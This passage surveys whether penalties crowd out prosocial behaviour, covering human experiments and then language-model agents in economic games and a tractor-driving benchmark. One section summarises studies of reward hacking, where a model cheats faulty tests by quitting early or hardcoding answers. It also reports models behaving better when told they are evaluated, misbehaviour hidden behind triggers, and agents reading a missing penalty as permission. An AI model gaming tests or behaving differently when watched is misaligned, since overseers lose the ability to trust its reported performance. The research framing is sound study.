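| New partner each round, incentives from the start | 1.84 | 4.24 |
| New partner each round, ten rounds without incentives first | 2.98 | 4.15 |
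| Same partner throughout, ten rounds without incentives first | 12.55 | 16.91 |

Effort was lower after incentives in every row, though the gap in the second row was not statistically significant. A first phase without incentives roughly halved the loss, perhaps because students had already seen that generous wages tend to bring generous effort. Fines and bonuses had similar results, so these data don't suggest that penalties have a stronger lasting effect than rewards.

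The last row shows why a comparison group matters. Pairs who had been through fines or bonuses ended with about the same effort as before the incentives, so a before-and-after comparison would have suggested no lasting harm. But pairs who never had incentives kept improving, and the others missed out on that improvement.

Gächter and colleagues then looked at where the loss came from. Agents who gave more than the minimum effort still reciprocated higher wages with more effort, at about the same rate as before. The main change was that principals offered lower wages, partly in response to the effort they had received earlier. In the groups that began with incentives, agents were also more likely to give the minimum at any given wage. The incentive's lasting effect therefore came largely from principals becoming less trusting, more than from any change in the social preferences of the agents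 it targeted.

If beliefs can produce a lasting effect, they might also explain the results of Falkinger and of Reeson and Tisdell. Students who have seen a scheme make their group selfish may expect the others to stay selfish, and so contribute less themselves. Someone who is willing to cooperate if others do would act this way even if their preferences had not changed.

Another possibility is that a mood carries over from one situation to the next. Herrmann and Orzen (2008) found that students cooperated less in a two-person game after a competitive contest than after an individual task with the same incentives. They suggested that some people cannot immediately switch off the rivalry. Such rivalry may last into the next game but fade within hours.

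Bowles and Polanía-Reyes do not claim that such experiments prove lasting change. They compare learning a preference to acquiring an accent, which happens slowly and mostly early in life, and they point out that upbringing and imitation work across whole populations. An experiment lasting a few hours cannot reproduce these processes. This also limits reassuring results, since a fine that has no lingering effect after an hour might still affect someone who grew up under it.

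Longer-run evidence is harder to interpret. Stephan Meier (2007) studied 11,379 Swiss students who could donate to funds for fellow students in need. Students whose donations were matched for one semester gave more during that semester but were substantially less likely to give in later ones. Over the whole period, matching slightly reduced average contributions, but the effect was not statistically significant. Burks and colleagues (2009) had bicycle messengers in Switzerland and the United States play a two-person game unrelated to their work. Messengers whose employers paid them by performance were 12 to 15 percent more likely to exploit a partner who had cooperated. Burks and colleagues compared only messengers who were unlikely to have chosen their employer for its pay scheme, but they did not assign the schemes themselves.

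Incentives can also leave people with stronger motives after they are removed. When Masclet and colleagues took away players' power to punish, those who had lost money to punishment kept contributing more than those who had received only disapproval. Falk, Fehr and Zehnder (2006) introduced a minimum wage in a hiring game and then abolished it. Workers kept refusing wages they would have accepted before it was introduced, apparently because it had changed their idea of a fair wage. The Swedish payments for vaccination, by contrast, had no detectable effect on later behaviour in either direction.

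### Three places for a penalty on an AI agent

How long a penalty affects an AI agent depends on whether it changes the language model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, or only its context, which is the text the model is given to work from. An operator who mentions a fine in the prompt changes only the context. The model is unchanged when the conversation ends, so any effect on its prosocial disposition is state-dependent. A penalty noted in the agent's memory, or in a record that many agents share, re-enters the context whenever an agent reads it, so its effect can last until someone deletes the entry. A developer who uses the penalty as a training signal changes the weights, which is the closest counterpart to an endogenous preference.

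Shared records might also reproduce the misperception in Hwang and Bowles's model. An agent that reads that others complied when they faced a fine may conclude that the fine was the reason and expect less of them without it. Users who copy successful or popular agents could then shift the mix of agents without anyone retraining a model. Both suggestions are inferences from an untested model of people.

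Studies of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task, give direct evidence that the stated meaning of a reward matters in training. Models that learn to do this can behave worse in unrelated situations. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found in four settings that a model picks up less of an unwanted behaviour if the training prompts explicitly ask for it. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on coding problems with faulty tests, which it could pass by quitting before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers. It learned to cheat almost every time, and afterwards it scored worse on tests of other misconduct, such as blackmail and framing a colleague. When the training prompt included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in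 this case", the model still learned to cheat but did about as well on the misconduct tests as models that had never cheated.

Only the description differed between the two versions; the reward and the cheating were the same. This resembles the human experiments in which a fine's message mattered more than its size. But the experiment rewarded a bad act and described it as acceptable, whereas a sanction penalizes a bad act and usually treats it as wrong. These experiments did not test whether a training penalty would teach a model something different if the prompt described it as a price. The basic effect is also unsettled. Jose and Stastny used one model and one training environment, and they report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts on other models.

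Jose and Stastny also tried to give reward hacking a benign meaning in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented it as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They then ran the same coding training without the special prompt. The model now described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning, but after learning to cheat it behaved worse on the misconduct tests than models that had never seen the documents. Documents did work when they linked reward hacking to a preference for judging acts by their consequences, which the model did not already associate with it. A developer who wants a model to regard fines as fair should therefore not treat its stated opinion as evidence of what it will learn from being fined in training.

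### The removal test for a model

A researcher can easily test whether a penalty has a lasting effect on a model with fixed weights. They can run the model under the penalty, then open a new conversation with no penalty and an empty memory, and compare it with copies that never faced the penalty. Gächter and colleagues needed separate groups of students for this comparison, since nobody can return a student to the state they were in before the first round. But because nothing carries over into the model's new conversation, both sets of copies will behave alike apart from random variation in their answers. This predictable result confirms that the effect was temporary, but it doesn't show whether the penalty displaced the agent's disposition while it was in force.

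A more informative version lifts the penalty in the middle of a conversation and leaves the history in view. If the agent then behaves worse than copies without that history, the cause is in the text, and the researcher can look for it by deleting parts, which experimenters cannot do with a person's memory. For example, deleting the record of what other agents did but keeping the announcement of the fine would help separate a change in expectations from a change in how the agent treats the situation.

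A model trained on a penalty can usefully be compared with a copy saved before that training, with no penalty mentioned to either. A consistent difference must come from the weights. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the training's effects may appear only in certain contexts. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes prompts like Jose and Stastny's as tying the unwanted behaviour to a special context, so it does not appear in ordinary use. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misbehaviour behind such triggers. A removal test therefore has to cover situations that resemble the training, including some that mention fines.

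A temporary effect can also become lasting. If a developer trains the next model on transcripts of agents working under a fine, that model may learn any changes in behaviour the fine caused. Removing the fine and retesting the current model would not detect this.

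## What a penalty and a social preference are in an AI agent

A penalty can change an AI agent's behaviour only if it reaches the agent or someone who controls it. An AI agent owns nothing, so when a platform fines it, someone else pays, and the agent may never learn of the fine.

### Who bears the penalty

| Penalty | Immediate effect | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Charge on the agent's budget | The agent has less to spend on its task | The principal, who supplied the money |
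| Lost access | The agent can no longer use a tool or platform | The principal, whose work stops |
| Lower reputation score | Other agents refuse to deal with it or ask for worse terms | The principal, unless it can simply open a new account |
| Liability | A court or regulator makes someone pay for the harm | The principal, the developer or an insurer |

Taking away an agent's access to a tool works even if the agent gives penalties no weight, because it cannot misuse a tool it doesn't have. The other penalties work only if someone responds to them. A principal can respond by rewriting the agent's instructions or switching to another agent, and a developer can retrain the model. The agent can respond only if the penalty appears in its context or a developer uses it as a training signal.

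Liability could also fall on whoever is best placed to change the agent's disposition. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, propose that courts presume a developer was not negligent if it disclosed how it rewarded its model in training, passed tests of the model's behaviour in economic games, and documented trials in simulated settings. Someone harmed by the model could still try to prove negligence. A stricter version would require insurance for high-impact systems, which would give insurers a reason to demand independent certification. Under either scheme, a penalty could strengthen an agent's prosocial disposition even if the agent never registered it, because the developer would have a reason to train for that disposition.

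### A loyal agent's objective

The subsidy model that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes use for people can also describe a loyal agent whose platform fines it for contributing too little. This applies their notation by analogy and is not a published model of AI agents. The agent chooses how much to contribute, a, so as to make the following as large as possible:

u = φA − g(a) − f(r − a) + a·v(c)

Here φA − g(a) is the principal's payoff, which is its share of the common project minus the cost of contributing. The rule requires a contribution of r, and f is the expected penalty for each unit of shortfall, meaning the size of the penalty times the chance that the platform imposes it. The last term is the agent's prosocial disposition. Each unit contributed is worth an extra v to the agent because it helps others, and v depends on the agent's context, c. The agent contributes until

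g′(a) = φ + f + v(c)

An AI agent differs from a human in two ways here. First, the material payoff belongs to the principal, so a penalty counts in f only if the principal bears it and the agent knows this. Second, the announcement of a fine is part of c, so it can change v directly. Separability holds if v(c) is the same whether or not the text mentions a fine.

Suppose an extra call to the online service that limits traffic earns the principal 5 cents and costs other users 8 cents in delays. An agent that counts other users' losses at 0.7 of their value treats those delays as a loss of 5.6 cents, which is more than the 5-cent gain, so it doesn't make the call. A 3-cent fine should make it more certain to hold back, since the total loss rises to 8.6 cents. But if the fine makes the agent count other users' losses at only 0.2 of their value, the total is just 4.6 cents, and the agent makes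 the call.

### A fine as the principal's permission

A loyal agent could respond to a fine in the same way even if it gave other users no weight. When the service only states a limit, the agent has to guess whether its principal would want it broken. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the principal would object, and that an objection would be as bad for the principal as losing 12 cents. The expected loss is 6 cents, so the agent forgoes the 5-cent gain. Now suppose the service announces a fine of 3 cents per extra call. The agent concludes that extra calls are a paid option and lowers its estimate of the chance of an objection to one in ten. The expected loss is now 1.2 cents plus the fine, or 4.2 cents. That is less than 5 cents, so the agent makes the call and pays the fine.

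This agent had no concern for others that the fine could have weakened. The fine changed its estimate of what the principal would accept, much as the Haifa parents may have learned from their fine that the day-care centre was lenient. The agent's inference is more reasonable if the fine appears in the principal's instructions. A principal who writes that the service charges 3 cents for each call over the limit, and does not forbid such calls, has apparently considered them and left the agent to weigh whether to make them.

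If fined agents make more calls, the cause could be a mistaken guess about the principal's wishes or crowding out. A researcher could separate the two by adding a sentence in which the principal forbids breaking the limit even when the fine is worth paying. If the fine still increases calls, a mistaken guess is unlikely to be the reason. Principals could also add this sentence as an easy precaution.

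### What crowding would require

A penalty can crowd out an agent's prosocial disposition only if the agent has one and the penalty changes how the agent interprets the situation. If the agent also acts to avoid the penalty itself, this may make up for a weaker disposition. If the agent responds only to what the penalty seems to mean, nothing offsets the loss, and even slight crowding out will reduce the behaviour the penalty was meant to increase.

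The evidence for each of these conditions comes from different experiments, most of which did not involve a penalty. The experiments also tested different models, and a model that meets one condition may not meet the others.

### Whether agents have a prosocial disposition

Some widely used models have cooperated far more than people do. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had the August 2024 version of GPT-4o play three two-player games in 50 sessions, and compared it with 112 people who had played the same games in an earlier study. In one game, the second player saw whether the first had cooperated and could gain by not cooperating in return. As the first player, GPT-4o cooperated 97 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for people. As the second player, it cooperated 98 percent of the time when the first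 player had cooperated, compared with 31 percent for people, and almost never when the first player had refused.

Lu and colleagues also estimated how strongly a player dislikes ending up ahead of the other. Their estimate was 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people, so GPT-4o acted as if it lost 0.61 points for each point of advantage. Chen and colleagues give GPT-4o's figure as 0.67 in their summary of the experiment, but either figure is more than twice the human one. In contrast, o3-mini and o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, almost never cooperated, except by accepting offers in a bargaining game where refusing would have left them with fewer points.

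Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models from 2024 and 2025 with and without such reasoning, across five model families. In their public goods game, four players each chose whether to put 100 points into a pool that was doubled and shared equally. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player could give 100 points to a partner, who received double. Each model made each choice 100 times.

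| Times the model cooperated, out of 100 | Public goods, no reasoning | Public goods, reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, no reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 | 95 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Thinking | 100 | 2 | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99 | 93 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off and on | 64 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

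GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so the first row alone is weak evidence of reasoning's effect. The Qwen comparison isolates reasoning better because Li and Shirado switched it on and off in a single model. They also asked GPT-4o to work through its decision in steps, and its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 percent with one step to 33 percent with fifteen. Reasoning does not always have this effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated almost as often with it as without it, and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated little even without it.

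Cooperation also depends on how a game is described. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine models play repeated two-player games, described first in neutral terms and then as business decisions with a moral side. In one moral version, two firms that had signed a contract to pool their earnings could misreport them. In the others, firms could misuse customers' private data or sell a harmful household cleaner because it was cheaper to make. Every model chose the cooperative option more often in the moral versions. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20.1 to 68.1 percent, and o3-mini's rose from 20.1 to 46.9 percent. Cooperation rates in the moral versions ranged from 7.9 percent for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3 percent for GPT-4o mini.

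GPT-4o cooperated about 20 percent of the time in one set of neutral games and more than 90 percent in two others. Some of this gap comes from the opponents, because in the first set Backmann and colleagues matched each model half the time with an opponent that never cooperated. This doesn't explain the whole gap, since a player that always cooperated with cooperators, and only with them, would still have cooperated about half the time. The games also differed in wording, in repetition, and in whether a low payoff could end the game early.

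A prosocial disposition is a *stable* tendency, and these results are only partly consistent with one. They suggest that many models will give weight to others' interests when prompted to, and that the wording of a game can be enough to prompt them. Models may also recognize the game. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found references to the economics literature in the reasoning of some recent open models, so these models' choices may partly repeat a textbook answer.

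### Whether agents register a penalty as a cost

Lu and colleagues varied the payoffs in each game, and GPT-4o's cooperation rate barely changed. When a player could gain 45 points by exploiting a cooperative partner, 15 percent of people cooperated, while GPT-4o cooperated 90 percent of the time. When the gain was only 5 points, those figures were 50 and 98 percent. Raising the stated value of a point from 50 cents to 5,000 dollars made no difference to GPT-4o's rate. The rate also stayed high when the model was told in its instructions that it was purely self-interested.

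Lu and colleagues read this as a lack of sensitivity to incentives, but a strong social preference could produce the same choices. In the game that rewards exploitation most, a player who exploits its partner earns 90 points and leaves the partner with 10. At the estimated dislike of being ahead, 0.61 per point, an 80-point lead is equivalent to losing 49 points. Exploiting the partner is therefore worth about 41 points, less than the 45 each player gets from cooperating. The estimated preference implies cooperation in all six versions. Because the estimate comes from the same choices, it cannot show that GPT-4o weighed the payoffs. The experiment also cannot show that GPT-4o ignored them, because exploitation never earned enough to outweigh the estimated preference.

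The reasoning models did respond to payoffs, much as a selfish player would. They therefore had little prosocial disposition to lose, while the one model that appeared to have such a disposition showed little sign of responding to payoffs. Training can produce a model that is cooperative and also adjusts its cooperation to the payoffs. Lu and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on 400 examples of a player who gives equal weight to its own payoff and to what would happen if everyone acted as it does. The retrained model always repaid cooperation in five of the six versions of the game, but only 32 percent of the time in the sixth, where the players' joint payoff is higher if one exploits the other (100) than if both cooperate (90).

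*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, June 2026) tests whether models work harder for outcomes they appear to value. Zhou and Ackerman first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The models' choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94 percent of the rest. Zhou and Ackerman then gave each model writing and translation tasks, framed as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a given outcome if the model's entry won.

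| Text in the prompt | Compared with | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high | An outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A direct appeal to make an effort | The same prompt without it | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

The judges were other language models, which did not see the prompts. They preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome about as often as chance would predict. The tasks were hard enough and the judges sensitive enough to show a difference, because the appeal to make an effort produced a large one. Harmful outcomes made the work worse. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices between outcomes are no evidence that those outcomes motivate a model in other settings.

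A platform should therefore be cautious about expecting an agent to take more care because a violation would cost its principal money. But Zhou and Ackerman offered benefits to third parties in return for better writing, rather than fining a model for a particular act. An agent that cannot write better when more is at stake may still be able to compare a 3-cent fine with a 5-cent gain.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, March 2026) found a similar gap between choosing a task and doing it well. The researchers tested older models, namely Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They added a sentence before the task. It promised a reward of 1,000 dollars, threatened punishment, or called the task futile. Promises of money and threats of punishment raised the models' ratings of their own motivation and made them more likely to choose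 that task over another. The effect on the quality of the work was mixed, but sentences that called a task meaningless or futile reliably made the work worse. A threat can thus steer a model's choice, though the model may have taken it only as a sign of which task the user cared about.

The most direct evidence that models take stated penalties into account comes from a farming game. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) ran nine models in July 2026 as drivers of two tractors bringing in corn. When an obstacle blocked the route, the model had to choose between driving over it and going around, which usually used 2 units of fuel. Driving over a rock used 10 units and damaged the tractor, while driving over a hay bale or an animal carried no penalty. All nine models went around at least 99 percent of the rocks, and seven of them drove over at least 92 percent of the hay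 bales. Those seven apparently avoided the rocks because of the stated penalty, since they rarely went around hay bales, which had none.

The game also tested whether a model spares fewer animals when going around them takes more fuel. Brazilek and colleagues varied the fuel needed for a detour between 1 and 8 units in six models, and the amount affected the behavior of four. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17 percent of the animals it met when a detour took 1 unit, and 38.7 percent when it took 8. GPT-5.6 Terra also killed more as detours took more fuel, but still spared about 95 percent at 8 units. The tractors never ran out of fuel, so the extra fuel that influenced these models had little effect on the harvest.

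The agent pays this price when it behaves well and a fine when it behaves badly. In the loyal agent's objective, a fine of 2 units favors going around as much as a 2-unit cut in the price of going around does. The two could still convey different things, since only a fine implies that somebody disapproves.

### Whether a penalty changes how agents read the situation

Brazilek and colleagues gave the models two versions of the instructions. Both said the crew's score depended on crops delivered and teamwork. The moral version added the driver's morality as a third criterion, without defining it, and asked the model to behave as it judged a moral agent should. Neither version mentioned animals.

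| Model | Animals driven over, moral version | Animals driven over, neutral version | Did the price of going around matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% | Yes |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | Not comparable | Yes |
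| Mistral Small 3.2 (no reasoning) | 88.8% | 92.2% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o mini (no reasoning) | 98.8% | 98.8% | Not tested |

Six reasoning models can be compared across the two versions. Sonnet 5 is excluded because its reasoning was effectively off in the neutral run. With the moral criterion, five of the six drove over fewer than 6 percent of the animals, and without it all six drove over more than 84 percent. In terms of the loyal agent's objective, adding the few words of the moral criterion raised the weight on an animal from less than 2 units of fuel to more than 2 in nearly every decision. With the criterion, Haiku 4.5 wrote that killing a pig was something "a genuinely moral agent would avoid", and under the neutral version it called the same pig "just an obstacle".

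The moral version both raised morality and made it part of the score, so the models may have spared animals to earn points or because the criterion reminded them of a norm. Brazilek and colleagues concede that the models' written reasoning fits both explanations. When they told Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 outright that the treatment of animals counted toward the score, both models drove over fewer than 1 percent of the animals. This result shows how well a stated score works on the act it names, but not how it affects the disposition behind the act.

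Apparent concern for others may also be loyalty to the principal. All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs, which suggests that some models spared farm animals because they belonged to the farm. Every model also took the neighbour's corn, even under the moral criterion. Taking the corn earned points, and the game never presented it as a moral choice.

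Ordinary operating rules could weaken the moral criterion. The instructions included four points on how the tractor worked, one of which was that it flattens whatever is in its path at no cost, except for rocks. When Brazilek and colleagues removed these points in August, Sonnet 5's kill rate fell from 18 to about 3 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 39 to about 4 percent. Replacing the points with filler text of the same length did not bring Gemini's rate back up, and no single point accounted for the effect. With the points included, Gemini cited the flattening rule in 61 percent of its kills and morality in 18 percent. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the points led the model to answer as an operator following a manual, but they did not establish why the points mattered only together.

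A schedule of fines would be the same kind of text, so it might weaken a moral instruction by making the agent's task look like following operating rules. But the game had no fine for killing an animal, and a fine could also have the opposite effect. Under the neutral version, DeepSeek V3.1 considered whether it was supposed to avoid the pig, noted that the instructions mentioned no penalty, and concluded that there was "no downside to driving over the pig". If a model treats the absence of a stated penalty as permission, adding a penalty might be what marks the act as wrong. Games in which agents can sanction one another test penalties combined with moral instructions more directly.

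Reasoning reduced harm to the animals, although it had reduced cooperation in Li and Shirado's games. Under the moral version, Haiku 4.5 drove over 4.5 percent of the animals with reasoning on and 94.3 percent with it off, and GPT-5 mini drove over 5.4 percent and 60.9 percent. The two results are compatible if reasoning leads models to give more weight to whatever consideration the text makes prominent, which is the payoff in a bare economic game and the moral criterion here. If so, reasoning agents would be especially sensitive to how a platform words its penalties.

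### Which human explanations could apply

Some explanations for crowding out in people require only that an AI agent draw conclusions from text, which language models routinely do. Others require that it mind being controlled or care how others see it.

A penalty can convey bad news to any agent that can draw inferences. An agent that reads of a small fine can conclude that the violation is minor or that many others commit it, just as DeepSeek V3.1 drew a conclusion from the absence of a penalty. It then lowers its estimate of the harm and has less reason to hold back. Resentment, which some players in the trust games may have felt, by contrast requires the agent to have a grievance, or to imitate one because the human writing it learned from is full of them.

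Moral disengagement splits in a similar way. The relief from guilt that a fine may bring requires human psychology, but an agent can infer from a fine that market rules apply, and act accordingly, without feeling anything. Cook and colleagues found this kind of shift in open models from 2024 and 2025 by Mistral, Microsoft, Google and other developers. Most of the models divided a sum of money almost equally with another player, but kept more for themselves when the task no longer looked like sharing, for example when it was presented as a currency exchange. GPT-5.6 Terra's rare kills in the farming game hint that a model can mistake a statement about an action's consequences for permission to take it. The model justified one kill by writing that the "boar is safe to pass per briefing", when the instructions had said only that the tractor would come to no harm.

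Control aversion is the hardest to carry over to AI agents, because a loyal agent already acts on someone else's instructions. An agent could infer from a rule that it is distrusted, as people seem to have done when a principal imposed a minimum. But it would need a reason to give less to a principal or platform that distrusted it, and none of these studies tested whether models have such a reason.

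The spoiled signal affects only agents that gain from looking good. Models may have learned something like a concern for looking good, since Sonnet 5 drove over 10.1 percent of the animals when told that the shift was an evaluation, compared with 19 percent when it was not told. Haiku 4.5 showed no reliable change. On a platform with reputation scores, a loyal agent can gain from looking good without caring about its image, because a good score gets its principal better terms. Suppose that voluntary restraint raises the score until the platform introduces a fine, after which other agents see restraint as an attempt to avoid the fine and stop rewarding it. The agent then has less reason to hold back, simply because restraint now benefits its principal less. A platform could limit that loss by scoring restraint separately where no fine applies.

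## Experiments that combine sanctions with prosocial dispositions in language-model agents

To find out whether a sanction displaces an AI agent's prosocial disposition, an experimenter has to vary both, so that some agents have neither, some have only one and some have both. The agents also need room to contribute more, and only a later phase without the sanction can show whether any change lasts. Several teams have run parts of this design with language-model agents, and one has varied contracts and prosocial instructions in the same experiment.

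### Punishment among agents

The option to punish free riders usually raises contributions among people, but Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found no such effect in agents. The study is a working draft and tests a single model family, Qwen 2.5, in six sizes. Groups of four agents played ten rounds of Fehr and Gächter's game, with the same 20 tokens and payoffs. In one version, each round had a second stage in which agents saw the others' contributions and could assign each of them up to 10 punishment points. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the recipient, who did not learn who had assigned it.

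| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Change | Extra punishment received per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |
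| People, in earlier experiments | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 | – |

No model could have matched the human gain, because all six ended above 8 tokens without punishment and so could have risen by less than 12. People's contributions decline over the rounds unless punishment prevents it, whereas the agents' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose. But the limit on how far contributions could rise does not explain why they fell.

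A fall in contributions under a sanction looks like strong crowding out. Teo tested one version of that idea by changing the sanction's name while keeping its payoffs the same. If "punishment" offended agents, or "fee" made free riding look like a purchase, contributions should have differed consistently between labels. They did not, and Teo concludes that the sanction's economic cost lowered contributions, not its connotations.

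The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Within each model size, changing the label moved the final contribution by between 1.7 and 4.8 tokens, and in three of the four sizes tested this was a larger change than the punishment stage had produced. The 7-billion model contributed 16.03 tokens when the sanction was called a fee, more than it contributed with no sanction. Either the wording affects models differently, or the figures are noisy enough to cast doubt on the original fall. Teo also never varied the cost of the sanction, so the role of cost is inferred from the failure of the labels.

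At three model sizes, contributions may have fallen because agents punished high contributors more than low ones. If the last column of the table counts points, each extra token that a 1.5-billion-parameter agent contributed drew 0.62 more punishment points, which reduced its payoff by about 1.9 tokens, on top of the 0.6 it lost by contributing. An agent that cared only about payoffs would respond by contributing less, and so would an agent whose concern for others had not changed. This explanation fails for the 3-billion-parameter model, whose contributions fell most although its agents did not punish high contributors more than low ones.

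These agents did not punish cooperators out of revenge, as people sometimes do. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was close to zero at every size. At two sizes, the tendency to punish high contributors was strongest in the first round, before anyone had been punished.

Teo's study may not test deterrence or crowding. Its appendix is meant to reproduce every prompt exactly, and the prompts for the contribution decision list past contributions and earnings but don't mention punishment. If the appendix is complete, a punished agent could notice only that it had earned less than expected. It would not have known about the penalty, so it could not have feared it or drawn any conclusion about the norm from it.

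Agents may also use sanctions to harm competitors. Misaligned agents can exploit simple enforcement schemes to gain an advantage over rivals, even if nobody trained or prompted them to do so. Schemes that track each agent's reliability and raise the penalty for repeated violations are harder to exploit.

### Agents that choose their own institution

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a game for 15 rounds. In each round, each agent first joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group whose members could not, and then chose how much of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members. In the sanctioning group, a reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1, and a punishment cost 1 token and took 3 from the recipient.

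| Model | Joined the sanctioning group | Average contribution | Punishments per reward | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0.50 | Increasingly cooperative |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0.05 | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 | Increasingly cooperative |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70.5% | 12.6 | 0.88 | Unstable |
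| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 | No change |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 42.9% | 9.3 | 0.22 | No change |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 0.08 | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 | Increasingly defecting |

The models that do not reason at length before answering all became more cooperative, and most of them nearly always joined the sanctioning group. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini left the sanctioning group and stopped contributing, while two settings of o3-mini contributed about the same amount whatever happened. o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini swung between cooperating and free riding, but each played only one game, so their instability could be due to chance.

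The models that sought out sanctions also contributed more, but this doesn't show that sanctions sustained cooperation, because the agents chose their group. Comparing human groups that voted for a fine with groups that voted against it has the same selection problem. o3-mini at the medium setting joined the sanctioning group every time and still contributed only about 11 tokens. Penalties also did little to sustain cooperation in the cooperative groups. GPT-4o punished almost nobody, and every model used more rewards than punishments. People in the human experiment that the study copies (Gürerk and colleagues, 2006) used 1.66 punishments for every reward.

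The agents' written reasons show one way a sanction could affect a disposition. In the group without sanctions, o1-mini wrote that there was "no mechanism to enforce or encourage cooperation" and concluded that it should contribute nothing. In the farming game, DeepSeek V3.1 similarly took the absence of a stated penalty as permission. An agent that reasons this way has learned to look for sanctions and may behave worse wherever they are missing. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues never assigned a model to either group, so they cannot separate that effect from the model's own preference for free riding.

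Tewolde's comparison of mechanisms, by contrast, has a clean baseline, in which the models hardly cooperated. The large improvement under contracts is strong evidence that contracts work on such agents, but it doesn't show whether contracts crowd out prosocial dispositions, since there was almost no cooperation to displace.

### Altruistic agents among ordinary ones

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had groups of ten agents play a public goods game for ten rounds. To add a prosocial disposition to some groups, they made one or two of the agents simple programs that contributed everything they had in every round. The other agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. The researchers tripled the group's contributions and divided the total equally, so an agent got back 0.3 tokens for each token it put in. Across 108 games, they also varied whether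 agents could see one another's contributions and whether agents knew when the game would end.

Without altruists, agents initially contributed about 55 percent of their wealth, and this share fell by about 3 percentage points per round. Adding one altruist almost stopped the decline, and adding two produced a slight rise. Showing everyone's individual contributions had about the same effect as adding one altruist.

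To find out why, Hu and colleagues split each agent's contribution into what the others actually gave, the agent's error in predicting it, and the difference between the agent's contribution and its prediction. They could do this because each agent had to predict the others' contributions before deciding on its own. With two altruists present, agents underestimated the others by 5 percentage points more than before. They also gave about 4 points less relative to their predictions. Hu and colleagues call this strategic free riding and conclude that the altruists improved the agents' surroundings while the agents' own moral preferences deteriorated.

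The agents did free ride, in that they gave less than they expected from others, but this need not reflect a weaker preference. Suppose everyone contributes 50 percent and expects the same of others. If two of an agent's nine partners become altruists, the partners' average rises to 61 percent. The agent underestimates this by 5 points and expects 56. If it raises its own contribution by half as much as its prediction rose, it gives 53, which is 3 points below its prediction. That gap accounts for most of the measured drop, yet the agent's rule for responding to others has not changed. Such partial matching is common. Teo's largest model raised its contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token it expected from the others, and 0.5 to 0.7 is typical of people who cooperate conditionally.

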